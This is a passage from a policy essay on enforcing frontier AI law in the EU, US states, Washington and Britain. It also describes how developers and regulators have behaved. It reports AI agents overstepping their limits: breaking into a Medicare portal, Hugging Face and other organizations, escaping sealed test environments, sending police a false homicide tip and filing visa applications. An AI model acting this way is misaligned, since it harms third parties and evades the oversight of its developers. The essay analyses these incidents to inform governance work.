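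The Commission also has to find violations. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that lawmakers defined an incident with finished AI systems in mind, before they added rules on models. The definition covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers may cause none of these, since lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects. The Commission's guidelines extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind the courts.

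It is also unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. The AI Office is short of staff. According to Christoph, the group Pour Demain recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With too few experts, the office could end up relying on what companies choose to tell it, even if it had every power in the Act.

### California, New York and Illinois

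California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first American law on frontier AI safety and describes SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as a stricter version. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois enacted its own law in July. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it goes further than the other two by requiring annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

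Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to set a national standard in practice, because frontier developers operate in these states as well as everywhere else. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California and Illinois laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations.

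The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, when it would apply safeguards, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from using models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use.

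A company can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, even if it promised more than the law required. The state does not approve the framework's contents, so this is management-based regulation, and a cautious company has a reason to promise little. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York (according to Public.Law's text of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*) and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three states require a warning within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These deadlines are short compared with the time between major releases, so late detection, which undermines tit-for-tat, would not be a problem for incidents that meet the definition.

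Many incidents will not meet the reporting threshold. LawAI, in recommending changes to SB 53, observes that theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is physically injured. A model deceiving its own developer counts only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk," which the developer has to judge. A foreign government could steal a frontier model, or an agent could escape and attack another company, and the developer would not have to report it if no one was physically hurt. The Illinois definitions are nearly identical.

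**Whistleblowers.** California and Illinois forbid developers to punish employees whose job is to handle critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the state, to federal authorities, and to people within the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, so it would not clearly protect someone whose employer objected to a conversation with METR.

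The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees in California can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The Illinois act creates no right to sue, so an employee there would have to rely on other laws. New York's list of violations that can lead to a penalty does not include retaliation.

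**Penalties.** In California, only the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty, which can be up to $1 million depending on how serious the violation is. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. These two laws follow the principle of escalation, though with only two steps.

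Legislators had considered harsher penalties. An analysis for the California Legislature records that the maximum in SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million, that some kinds of incident now counted only if they caused actual harm, and that contractors lost whistleblower protection. A version of the bill that Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) analyzed in August 2025 also included independent audits, which the final law omits. An earlier version of New York's law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), allowed penalties of $10 million. The texts do not show who asked for the changes. Critics of the industry may suspect its lobbyists, but a legislator may also have accepted a weaker bill to avoid another veto.

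New York and Illinois also have a rule that is closer to business registration than to drug licensing. *Section 1428* (2026) of New York's law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the law gives officials no power to reject a company because its model is dangerous. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year.

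### Trust but verify

Supporters describe California's approach as "trust but verify." Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, people may be hurt. SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence. The state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, while public bodies check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* treats the law as a first step and says California still needs better independent evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents.

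The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ayres and Braithwaite held a similar view of fast-changing industries, provided the regulator could step in when trust failed.

Critics object that California relies on trusting developers and has little power to verify what they report. LawAI objects that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a safety framework. It also objects that an incident report needs only a date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, and that nothing in SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation. The summaries of internal risk cover only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so a company can reveal less by assessing less. California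 officials have some general powers to investigate businesses, but LawAI wants the office to be able to compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved, and publish its findings.

The definition of a frontier model is another problem, because as developers learn to train models more efficiently, they can build dangerous ones without reaching 10^26 operations. LawAI could not tell from public information whether the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was above this threshold. It recommends requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models. California's governor has ordered officials to propose changes to the law, including a wider definition of an incident.

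Illinois adds some verification, since auditors will see unredacted documents and report whether a developer has substantially complied. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. If a developer follows a weak framework, the auditor will still have to report that it complied.

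Other critics trust regulators of any kind less. A LawAI article on liability argues that approval systems invite regulatory capture and keep out new competitors. It proposes making developers pay for the harm their systems cause, regardless of how careful they were. Legislators would not have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, and courts are harder to capture than agencies. New Jersey bill A5090 would let the state's attorney general seek penalties and damages when an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Legislators have introduced related liability bills in New York and Rhode Island.

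Liability could impose the large payments that SB 53 lacks. It suits harms like a break-in at another company, where the victim survives to sue and the developer can pay. It is much less useful against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts.

### The federal government

Federal evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation get access to models through voluntary agreements. These agreements give them information but no way to penalize a developer that withdraws.

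In September 2026 the White House added the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes promises to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, give safety staff enough authority, hire independent auditors, and have a board committee review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding," but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

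The companies later accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By December 31, 2026: form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027: have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

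The auditors have no set deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

The Cato Institute welcomed the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered. The accord belongs at the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's industry pyramid, where self-regulation needs a threat of harsher rules behind it. Dates at least let outsiders see whether a company has kept its promises. But according to Duball, Trump still opposes federal legislation, which weakens the threat of harsher rules.

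Members of Congress have proposed letting the government block dangerous models, and the next Congress will have a Democratic majority. LaCasse reports that Bill Gates has urged lawmakers to create a standalone AI regulator. Until a bill passes, these proposals may influence companies as threats, but officials cannot enforce them.

The federal government has one severe sanction, but it has little to do with safety rules. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets agencies exclude a supplier that they consider a significant risk to national security. In March 2026 the Department of Defense used the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the department use its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted a contract that allowed all lawful use.

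A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion, and Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider. LawAI thinks the judges read the law too broadly, because they defined "manipulate" so widely that almost any deliberate design choice could make a supplier a risk, while Congress was worried about spies and sabotage. The government can reply that it has to control the tools its forces depend on, whatever a supplier's motives.

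From the viewpoint of responsive regulation, this sanction creates the wrong incentive, because it penalized a company for keeping a restriction on its own product. Other developers may conclude that they can lose government business by having a strict policy, whereas a safety regulator would want to encourage such policies.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that developers agree to share. In December 2026 developers also signed the Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting in Scotland hosted by King Charles III. LaCasse reports that the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and America, drafted the principles.

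The ten principles include making models "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping humans in control of them. LaCasse says it is unclear how binding they are. A principle as general as honesty would also be as hard to enforce as the rule that company accounts must be "true and fair." The institute may learn in detail how a model behaves, but neither its tests nor the principles give officials a penalty to impose on a developer that ignores the results.

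### Fines and revenue

Christoph estimates that a 3% fine on Alphabet, the owner of Google DeepMind, would exceed €9 billion, which implies a yearly turnover of more than €300 billion. The table compares the maximum fines with that turnover, with a hypothetical developer's yearly revenue of $50 billion, and with the $500 million at which the heaviest duties in the state laws begin. It treats a euro and a dollar as equal.

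| Yearly revenue | California: $1 million | New York and Illinois, later violation: $3 million | EU: 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2%, or 18 hours of revenue | 0.6%, or 2 days | $15 million, or 11 days |
| $50 billion | 0.002%, or 11 minutes | 0.006%, or 32 minutes | $1.5 billion, or 11 days |
| $300 billion (Alphabet, at least) | 0.0003%, or 2 minutes | 0.001%, or 5 minutes | $9 billion, or 11 days |

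The state penalties apply to each violation, so a company could owe more than the table shows. But California would have to prove 1,500 violations, each penalized at the full rate, to match the EU's maximum for the $50 billion developer.

Suppose this developer could release a model one week earlier by skipping a test its framework requires, and that this would raise that week's revenue by 1%. A week's revenue is about $962 million, so the developer would gain $9.6 million. A $3 million fine would not deter it even if the state caught it every time. The $10 million maximum that legislators dropped in California would have barely exceeded the gain. Under the EU's maximum of $1.5 billion, the developer would expect to lose money on average if it thought its chance of paying the full fine was more than about 1 in 156.

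This comparison leaves out bad publicity, which a state lawsuit would certainly bring and which could cost a developer more than a small fine. It also assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate. Even together, these points don't close the gap between EU and state fines. The Act's ceiling is lower than those in some other EU laws. Christoph gives maximums of 4% of turnover for breaches of data protection law and 6% under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

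### Missing levels

The EU's pyramid has few gaps on paper. It doesn't require approval before release, so a developer can put a dangerous model on the market before the Commission has examined it. Anyone persuaded by the case for approval would consider this the most serious gap. In practice, the AI Office's shortage of experts may matter more, because it affects every level above dialogue.

California has only the lowest levels of the enforcement pyramid. The state can require a framework and seek a modest penalty when a developer ignores it. SB 53 does not let the state inspect developers, order them to fix problems, suspend a model, or seek a fine big enough to matter to a large developer. New York and Illinois share most of these gaps. Ayres and Braithwaite warned about agencies whose only sanction was too drastic to use. These states have the opposite problem, because they can use their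 sanctions freely but the sanctions are too mild to change much.

General laws could fill part of the gap. Duball reports that lawyers have brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, under a California computer fraud law. LawAI sees a reasonable argument for using the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in such cases, but courts would have to decide whether a company intended what its agents did. LawAI wants Congress to extend the act to developers that recklessly let agents break into computers. Prosecutors could then threaten a criminal case, the next level above a civil penalty in Ayres and Braithwaite's example.

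At the US federal level, the enforcement pyramid has voluntary commitments at the bottom, exclusion from government contracts for reasons unrelated to safety at the top, and very little in between. Britain has voluntary arrangements with no sanctions behind them.

The American states' powers may also not last. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI shortly before New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A developer that expects Congress to override the state laws has less reason to build a good record with state officials, as Scholz's model predicts for a firm that doubts there will be another round.

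The Daily Herald reported that Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, blamed the lack of a federal law on politicians who are "captive to special interests." He may be right, but his accusation at a signing ceremony falls well short of the proof that Carpenter and Moss would require. Members of Congress also disagree about what a law should contain.

### Competition between countries

Even a complete pyramid would be weak if no government was willing to use the sanctions at the top. The usual objection, as LawAI sets it out, is that Chinese companies already produce models close to the frontier, so if American developers stopped and Chinese ones carried on, the danger would remain and China would take the lead. A president who believed this would be unlikely to let a regulator withdraw an important American model. Developers would know this, so the threat would have little effect on them.

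The objection is strong against a halt to the whole industry but weaker against a sanction on one company. The United States has several frontier developers, so if a regulator suspended a model from one of them, customers could switch to another American model. The country would temporarily lose some capacity, and the other developers would have a new reason to follow the rules. Only a developer far ahead of its rivals could argue convincingly that its country could not do without it.

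The dispute with Anthropic also shows that competition with China does not always protect a company from sanctions. The Department of Defense was willing to exclude a leading American developer from its systems, presumably to its own disadvantage. But officials acted in the name of national security, and they might be much less willing to accept that disadvantage to enforce a safety rule.

Competition restricts the Commission differently. Most of the developers it oversees are American, so it would rarely be holding back a leading European one. But withdrawing a popular model could leave European businesses with worse tools than their competitors abroad, and the US government might treat it as an attack on American industry. The Commission could more easily defend a narrower measure, such as restricting one dangerous capability until the developer fixes it.

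Fines raise fewer of these difficulties, because the model stays available and the company can keep improving it. International competition is therefore a reason to strengthen the middle of the pyramid, where American states' sanctions are weakest. Competition does not explain why the states' fines are so low, since fining a $50 billion company $100 million for ignoring its safety framework would hardly give China the lead.

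A deal between the United States and China could make it possible to use stronger sanctions. LawAI notes that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for slower development, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed restricting China's access to advanced chips and negotiating limits with it. LawAI argues that these two aims conflict in the long run. China would have little reason to accept limits on using AI to improve AI if the United States also kept it short of chips, because better algorithms are its main chance of catching up. LawAI would therefore offer China equal access to chips in return for mutual limits, much as the United States and the Soviet Union accepted rough equality in nuclear weapons.

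Many American officials would think that concedes too much, since China might use the chips to overtake the United States. Both governments would also need a way to detect cheating. But if such a deal held, a regulator in either country could stop a dangerous model without handing the lead to the other.

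## How developers and regulators have behaved so far

Tit-for-tat requires a regulator to notice when a developer cheats, punish it, and relent once it reforms. By December 2026, developers had volunteered a good deal of information but had also weakened or failed to keep some of their promises. They had discovered several of their worst incidents themselves, weeks or months after they happened. The US government had briefly forced one developer's models offline, and the European Commission was moving slowly toward formal investigations of two developers.

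### Promises

Most leading Western developers signed the EU's voluntary code, but Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did sign the White House accord of September 2026, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary.

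A critic could say that Meta accepted an unenforceable promise but refused one that a regulator might use against it. Meta could answer that it objected to the code's contents. The Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the code, so how well the company meets its legal duties will reveal more than its decision about signing.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used public disclosures to score 16 companies on promises dating from 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. This is surprising, because the chemical industry's record suggests that companies keep promises that protect their own property. The most likely explanation is secrecy, since a company that guards its weights well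 but says nothing about it scores the same as one that leaves them exposed. A regulator that relied on public statements could not tell these companies apart either, so it could not reward the careful one.

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a report on the model's safety tests until weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honoring them. The commitments carried no penalty, so Google risked only embarrassment even if it had broken them.

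### Changes to safety frameworks

Developers have also changed their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The next month, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to leave out some insiders, about a week before it first applied the standard to a new model. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that stopping would help nobody while its competitors carried on.

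Both companies published their changes. Their reasons fit the earlier analysis of racing, in which a developer becomes less willing to comply as the reward for getting ahead grows. Another, more sympathetic explanation is that the first frameworks made promises about safeguards that nobody had yet built, and some of those promises were bound to prove unworkable. Anthropic also took on new duties, including more frequent reports on model behavior, such as *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and risk reports every three to six months.

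The timing of changes to limits helps distinguish these explanations. A company that is learning should sometimes tighten a limit against its own interest, and should loosen one when it has new evidence about the risk. If it loosens limits mainly when a model is about to reach them, it is probably adjusting them to fit the model. Anthropic's change of May 2025 looks bad by this test, though one case does not establish a habit.

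### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website is unusually well documented because a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened:

- **June 19:** An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved some non-public data.
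- **By August 12:** OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review covering billions of test and training runs.
- **September 10:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- **September 11:** The agency's staff found the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **September 15:** They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.
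- **About September 19:** The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

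The prime minister's office learned of the portal breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and record the breach, then at least 29 more to tell the agency. The government took the last nine days to inform its own leaders.

OpenAI has a fair excuse for the first delay, since the breach was hidden among billions of runs, but the month after that is harder to excuse. A company trying to hide the breach would not have written to the agency, and OpenAI offered it a briefing and evidence. OpenAI also said its review had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. But it reported a break-in at a government system through an inbox for the public, which is odd. The company's internal messages from August and September would show whether its staff were still checking the facts or were arguing over whether to tell anyone.

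The messages show that government staff were also worried about publicity, because OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to reveal it.

If a round in Scholz's game lasts three months, Australia learned of the breach within one round. That would be fast enough to support tit-for-tat, but the government had no penalty ready and depended on OpenAI to detect the breach. A heavy fine for the breach itself might have led other developers to search their records less carefully. A regulator could avoid this by being lenient about breaches that companies find themselves, much as the FAA's reporting programs spare airlines that come forward, and severe about delays in reporting them. OpenAI would then have had to answer mainly for those 29 days of delay.

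### Anthropic's October report

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. This led Anthropic to look for the same problem in its own records, though no regulator had ordered it to. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organizations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic published the results on July 30.

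Anthropic then paused some work, to its own disadvantage. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company temporarily halted some training, as well as outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. But its models were also doing things it had not yet noticed. The dates below come from *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) and *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026). The day of the tip comes from *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026).

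- **May:** A model submitted a visa application through the US State Department's public website.
- **July 18:** A model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.
- **August:** A model submitted 19 more visa applications.
- **Late September:** Anthropic discovered the incidents.
- **October 7:** It told the Philadelphia police.
- **October 8:** It told the State Department.
- **October 9:** It published a report, and a White House task force responded the same day.

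The State Department processed none of the applications. Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal and did not name the organizations, partly at their request. It said it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

Anthropic told the police and the State Department within about two weeks of learning about the false tip and the visa applications, roughly half the time OpenAI took in the Medicare case. But it was no better than OpenAI at noticing the problem, since the false tip went undiscovered for more than two months and the first visa application for at least four. Nineteen of the 20 applications came after the disclosure in July. The July review had looked for models that reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, so it could easily have missed a model misusing an ordinary online form.

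In Anthropic's defense, it disclosed the incidents voluntarily, and nobody outside the company had connected the tip or the applications with its models. A suspicious reader might still think it called the incidents minor to protect itself. An outside evaluator with access to the same logs could settle this by checking whether the published cases were the worst ones.

Members of Congress had already been asking how Anthropic decides what to report. Rep. Casar's office led a demand for information on August 10, and the company answered two weeks later. A follow-up letter asked for the company's rules on when staff must tell its leaders, the people affected and the government. Those rules would help explain any delay between discovery and disclosure, but they would not explain why discovery took so long.

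### Washington's response

The White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said. But Curi and colleagues observe that the statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. When the task force began work later that month, it again told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

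The statement was tougher than the administration's statements in September. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The administration had now moved up the enforcement pyramid from persuasion to a warning, without stating a next step.

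Federal law gives officials no power to withdraw a model for safety reasons, but in June the administration achieved the same result with export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, warned the government of a weakness in the safeguards of Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telephoned Dario Amodei to say that export controls were coming. Complying meant taking the models offline, which Lutnick confirmed was the goal.

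Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency rejected the company's first changes as insufficient, so it made more. Agencies gradually approved them, and the models returned on July 1.

The government punished, refused to accept a superficial reform, and relented after a better one, which in outline is what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. The episode also makes a drastic sanction look more credible than it does in the usual argument about competition with China. But the government began near the top of the pyramid, delivering the warning and the penalty in the same phone call.

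It is also unclear whether Anthropic had behaved worse than its rivals. Cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. If so, the government may have singled out a company it was already fighting, since the Department of Defense had excluded Anthropic in March over its limits on military use. A more charitable explanation is that officials acted first where someone had reported a problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also on hold while the company talked with the government daily, which slightly favors this explanation. Officials could have settled the question by testing other companies' models for the weakness and publishing the results.

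All of this looks more like the opposite of capture, an error in Scholz's game in which an agency is harsh with a firm whatever the firm does. That harshness removes the reward for complying, just as leniency removes the penalty for cheating.

### The Commission's path to investigations

The European Commission has moved up its pyramid in smaller steps. It first used its AI Act powers in August 2026, the month they took effect, to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies.

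OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over some documents after their summer incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Virkkunen said in October that the requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

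On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. As of December 6, the Commission would say only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

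This is the most orderly example of escalation in frontier AI so far. The Commission accepted voluntary help, found it inadequate, and used a legal power to ask for more. Both companies had signed the code, which was supposed to earn them greater trust, but the Commission still used that power on them. But an investigation is still far from a penalty, and we don't yet know whether the Commission would relent if the companies reformed.

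The biggest legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research. Some lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover the incidents, because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has been escalating its response under a law that does not cover the worst incidents so far.

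Critics could read the Commission's four months of requests as reluctance to confront powerful American companies. But a careful regulator would also need time to learn whether any European organization had been hit, which was one of the Commission's questions. The replies should help show which explanation is right. If they reveal a breach of the Act and the Commission doesn't open a case, it should publicly explain why. If it closes the matter because the research exemption applies, it can publish its legal reasoning for others to check.

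### Lobbying and campaign money

Official leniency can also begin earlier, when lawmakers decide what regulators may do. Wei and colleagues interviewed their experts in January and February 2024, before most of the laws and incidents discussed here. According to a count they cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. Experts named direct advocacy as a channel of influence in 13 of the 17 interviews, and the management of information in nine.

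Most of these experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas Stigler would have expected large companies to seek strict rules that keep out competitors. One expert described "weak requirements baked into legally binding requirements." The experts also mentioned attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by broadening an exemption for open-source models and raising the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced.

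Wei and colleagues define capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Their experts proposed 14 goals for AI regulation, so they may have disagreed about which outcomes were against the public interest. Wei and colleagues warn that accusing a government of capture while it is still debating the rules could be premature.

Later work is harsher. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies' control over regulation and public debate poses a significant threat to the rule of law and, in their subtitle, accuse governments of complicity. Companies have acquired more ways to exert influence since 2024. But proving capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense requires showing that this influence changed a rule for the worse, not just that it exists.

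AI money now supports candidates on both sides of the debate over regulation. The backers of a $125 million fund for candidates who prefer lighter regulation include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They may be trying to buy weak laws, which would be regulatory capture. They may equally believe that strict laws would delay useful technology, and be helping candidates who already agreed with them. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing how members of Congress voted on AI before and after receiving the money, and by comparing them with similar members who received none.

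Anthropic's $20 million for candidates who favor safety rules is open to suspicion too. Stigler might have guessed that an established developer wanted rules that smaller competitors could not afford. Anthropic would say that its warnings about AI are sincere. That would be easier to believe if it supported provisions that cost it more than its rivals, such as penalties that rise with revenue or inspections of unreleased models.

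The cut in the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 can also be read both ways. Letters, meeting records and successive drafts could show who asked for the lower figure and what reason they gave.

### Drafting the EU code

The EU's code raises the same problem, since the companies it covers helped shape it. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and invited comments from about 1,000 participants. Developers of general-purpose models also got separate workshops with these experts. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the second draft's list of risks that signatories had to assess to a list of risks they could consider.

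Civil society groups could reasonably suspect that companies had used their extra access to remove a duty. However, developers know things about testing models that drafters need to learn. The drafters may also have wanted the code to focus on catastrophic risks because other European laws already deal with discrimination. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the industry did not get everything it wanted, although a company may object to a rule that is already weak in the hope of weakening it further.

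Comparing the workshop minutes with each draft would help to decide between these readings. The workshops worked as intended if the drafters accepted companies' requests that came with evidence and rejected the rest. The suspicion of capture would be much stronger if they accepted requests without evidence and gave outside groups no chance to reply. Under tripartism, outside groups would have attended the workshops and would not need the minutes to learn what happened.

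### Moves between governments and developers

People move between developers and governments. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. In Britain, Jade Leung went from OpenAI to the government's AI Security Institute. Rishi Sunak, who had set up that institute when he was prime minister, later became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft.

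The movement of staff between frontier AI developers and government can be read as a sign of capture. Officials who might want a job at a developer have a reason to treat it gently, and people who come from one may share its view of the risks. An innocent explanation is that very few people understand frontier models, and most of them have worked for the companies that build them. A government that refused to hire them would depend even more on what developers chose to reveal.

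The dispute of June 2026 is a small piece of evidence against the idea that hiring an agency's former director gets a company easier treatment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed institute that Kelly had directed, told Kelly's new employer that its first fixes were not good enough. But Kelly had led the institute mainly under the previous administration, and officials already under orders to be tough had little room to do favors.

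Less publicized decisions would make a better test, such as how long an institute spends testing each company's models and how bluntly it reports a failure. Researchers could compare how the same officials treat their former employers and those companies' rivals, but they would need the institutes' unpublished results.

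## Whether the defense covers AI governance researchers

Ayres and Braithwaite's case is for cooperation by an agency that can punish, so it does not directly apply to most AI governance researchers, who work for universities, think tanks and nonprofits. These organizations cannot pass laws or impose fines, whereas government institutes at least belong to a state that can.

In Scholz's pollution game, evasion saves the firm $1 million a year. If nobody punishes evasion, the firm does best to evade forever, however patient it is. Researchers can still threaten to leave. Suppose they notice any evasion within a year and then stop working with the firm for good. If the firm's discount factor, δ, is 0.8, it will comply to keep them only if their cooperation is worth at least $1.25 million a year to it. But researchers whose reputations are worth that much to the firm also lend it a lot of credibility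 while they stay.

Responsive regulation can defend researchers' work with frontier AI developers only if that work helps people who have more power than the researchers do. Their work might make sanctions easier to use, make violations easier to detect, or strengthen outside scrutiny.

### From research to enforcement

Officials can use a sanction more easily when the rule behind it is precise. If researchers turn a duty to test "adequately" into a list of particular tests, a regulator can prove a violation by showing that a developer skipped one of them. This work helps most where the penalties are large, as in the EU. Where there are no sanctions, it helps only if lawmakers later create some.

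Faster detection also makes cheating less attractive, but in Scholz's game a violation counts as detected only when someone who can punish the firm learns of it. A researcher who reports a dangerous fault only to the developer may get it fixed, which is worth doing, but doesn't reduce the developer's incentive to cheat.

Researchers can strengthen outside scrutiny by explaining technical documents to campaigners, journalists and lawmakers, who might otherwise have to take a developer's word. But ten think tanks that rely on the same developer for money and data may add little more scrutiny than a single think tank would, as with nonprofits that share the same donors.

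Defenders of collaboration reply that researchers supply knowledge regulators lack. If independent researchers refuse to deal with developers, officials may have to learn from the developers' staff. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* points out that the industry controls the data scientists need, so researchers who keep their distance may also know too little to be useful.

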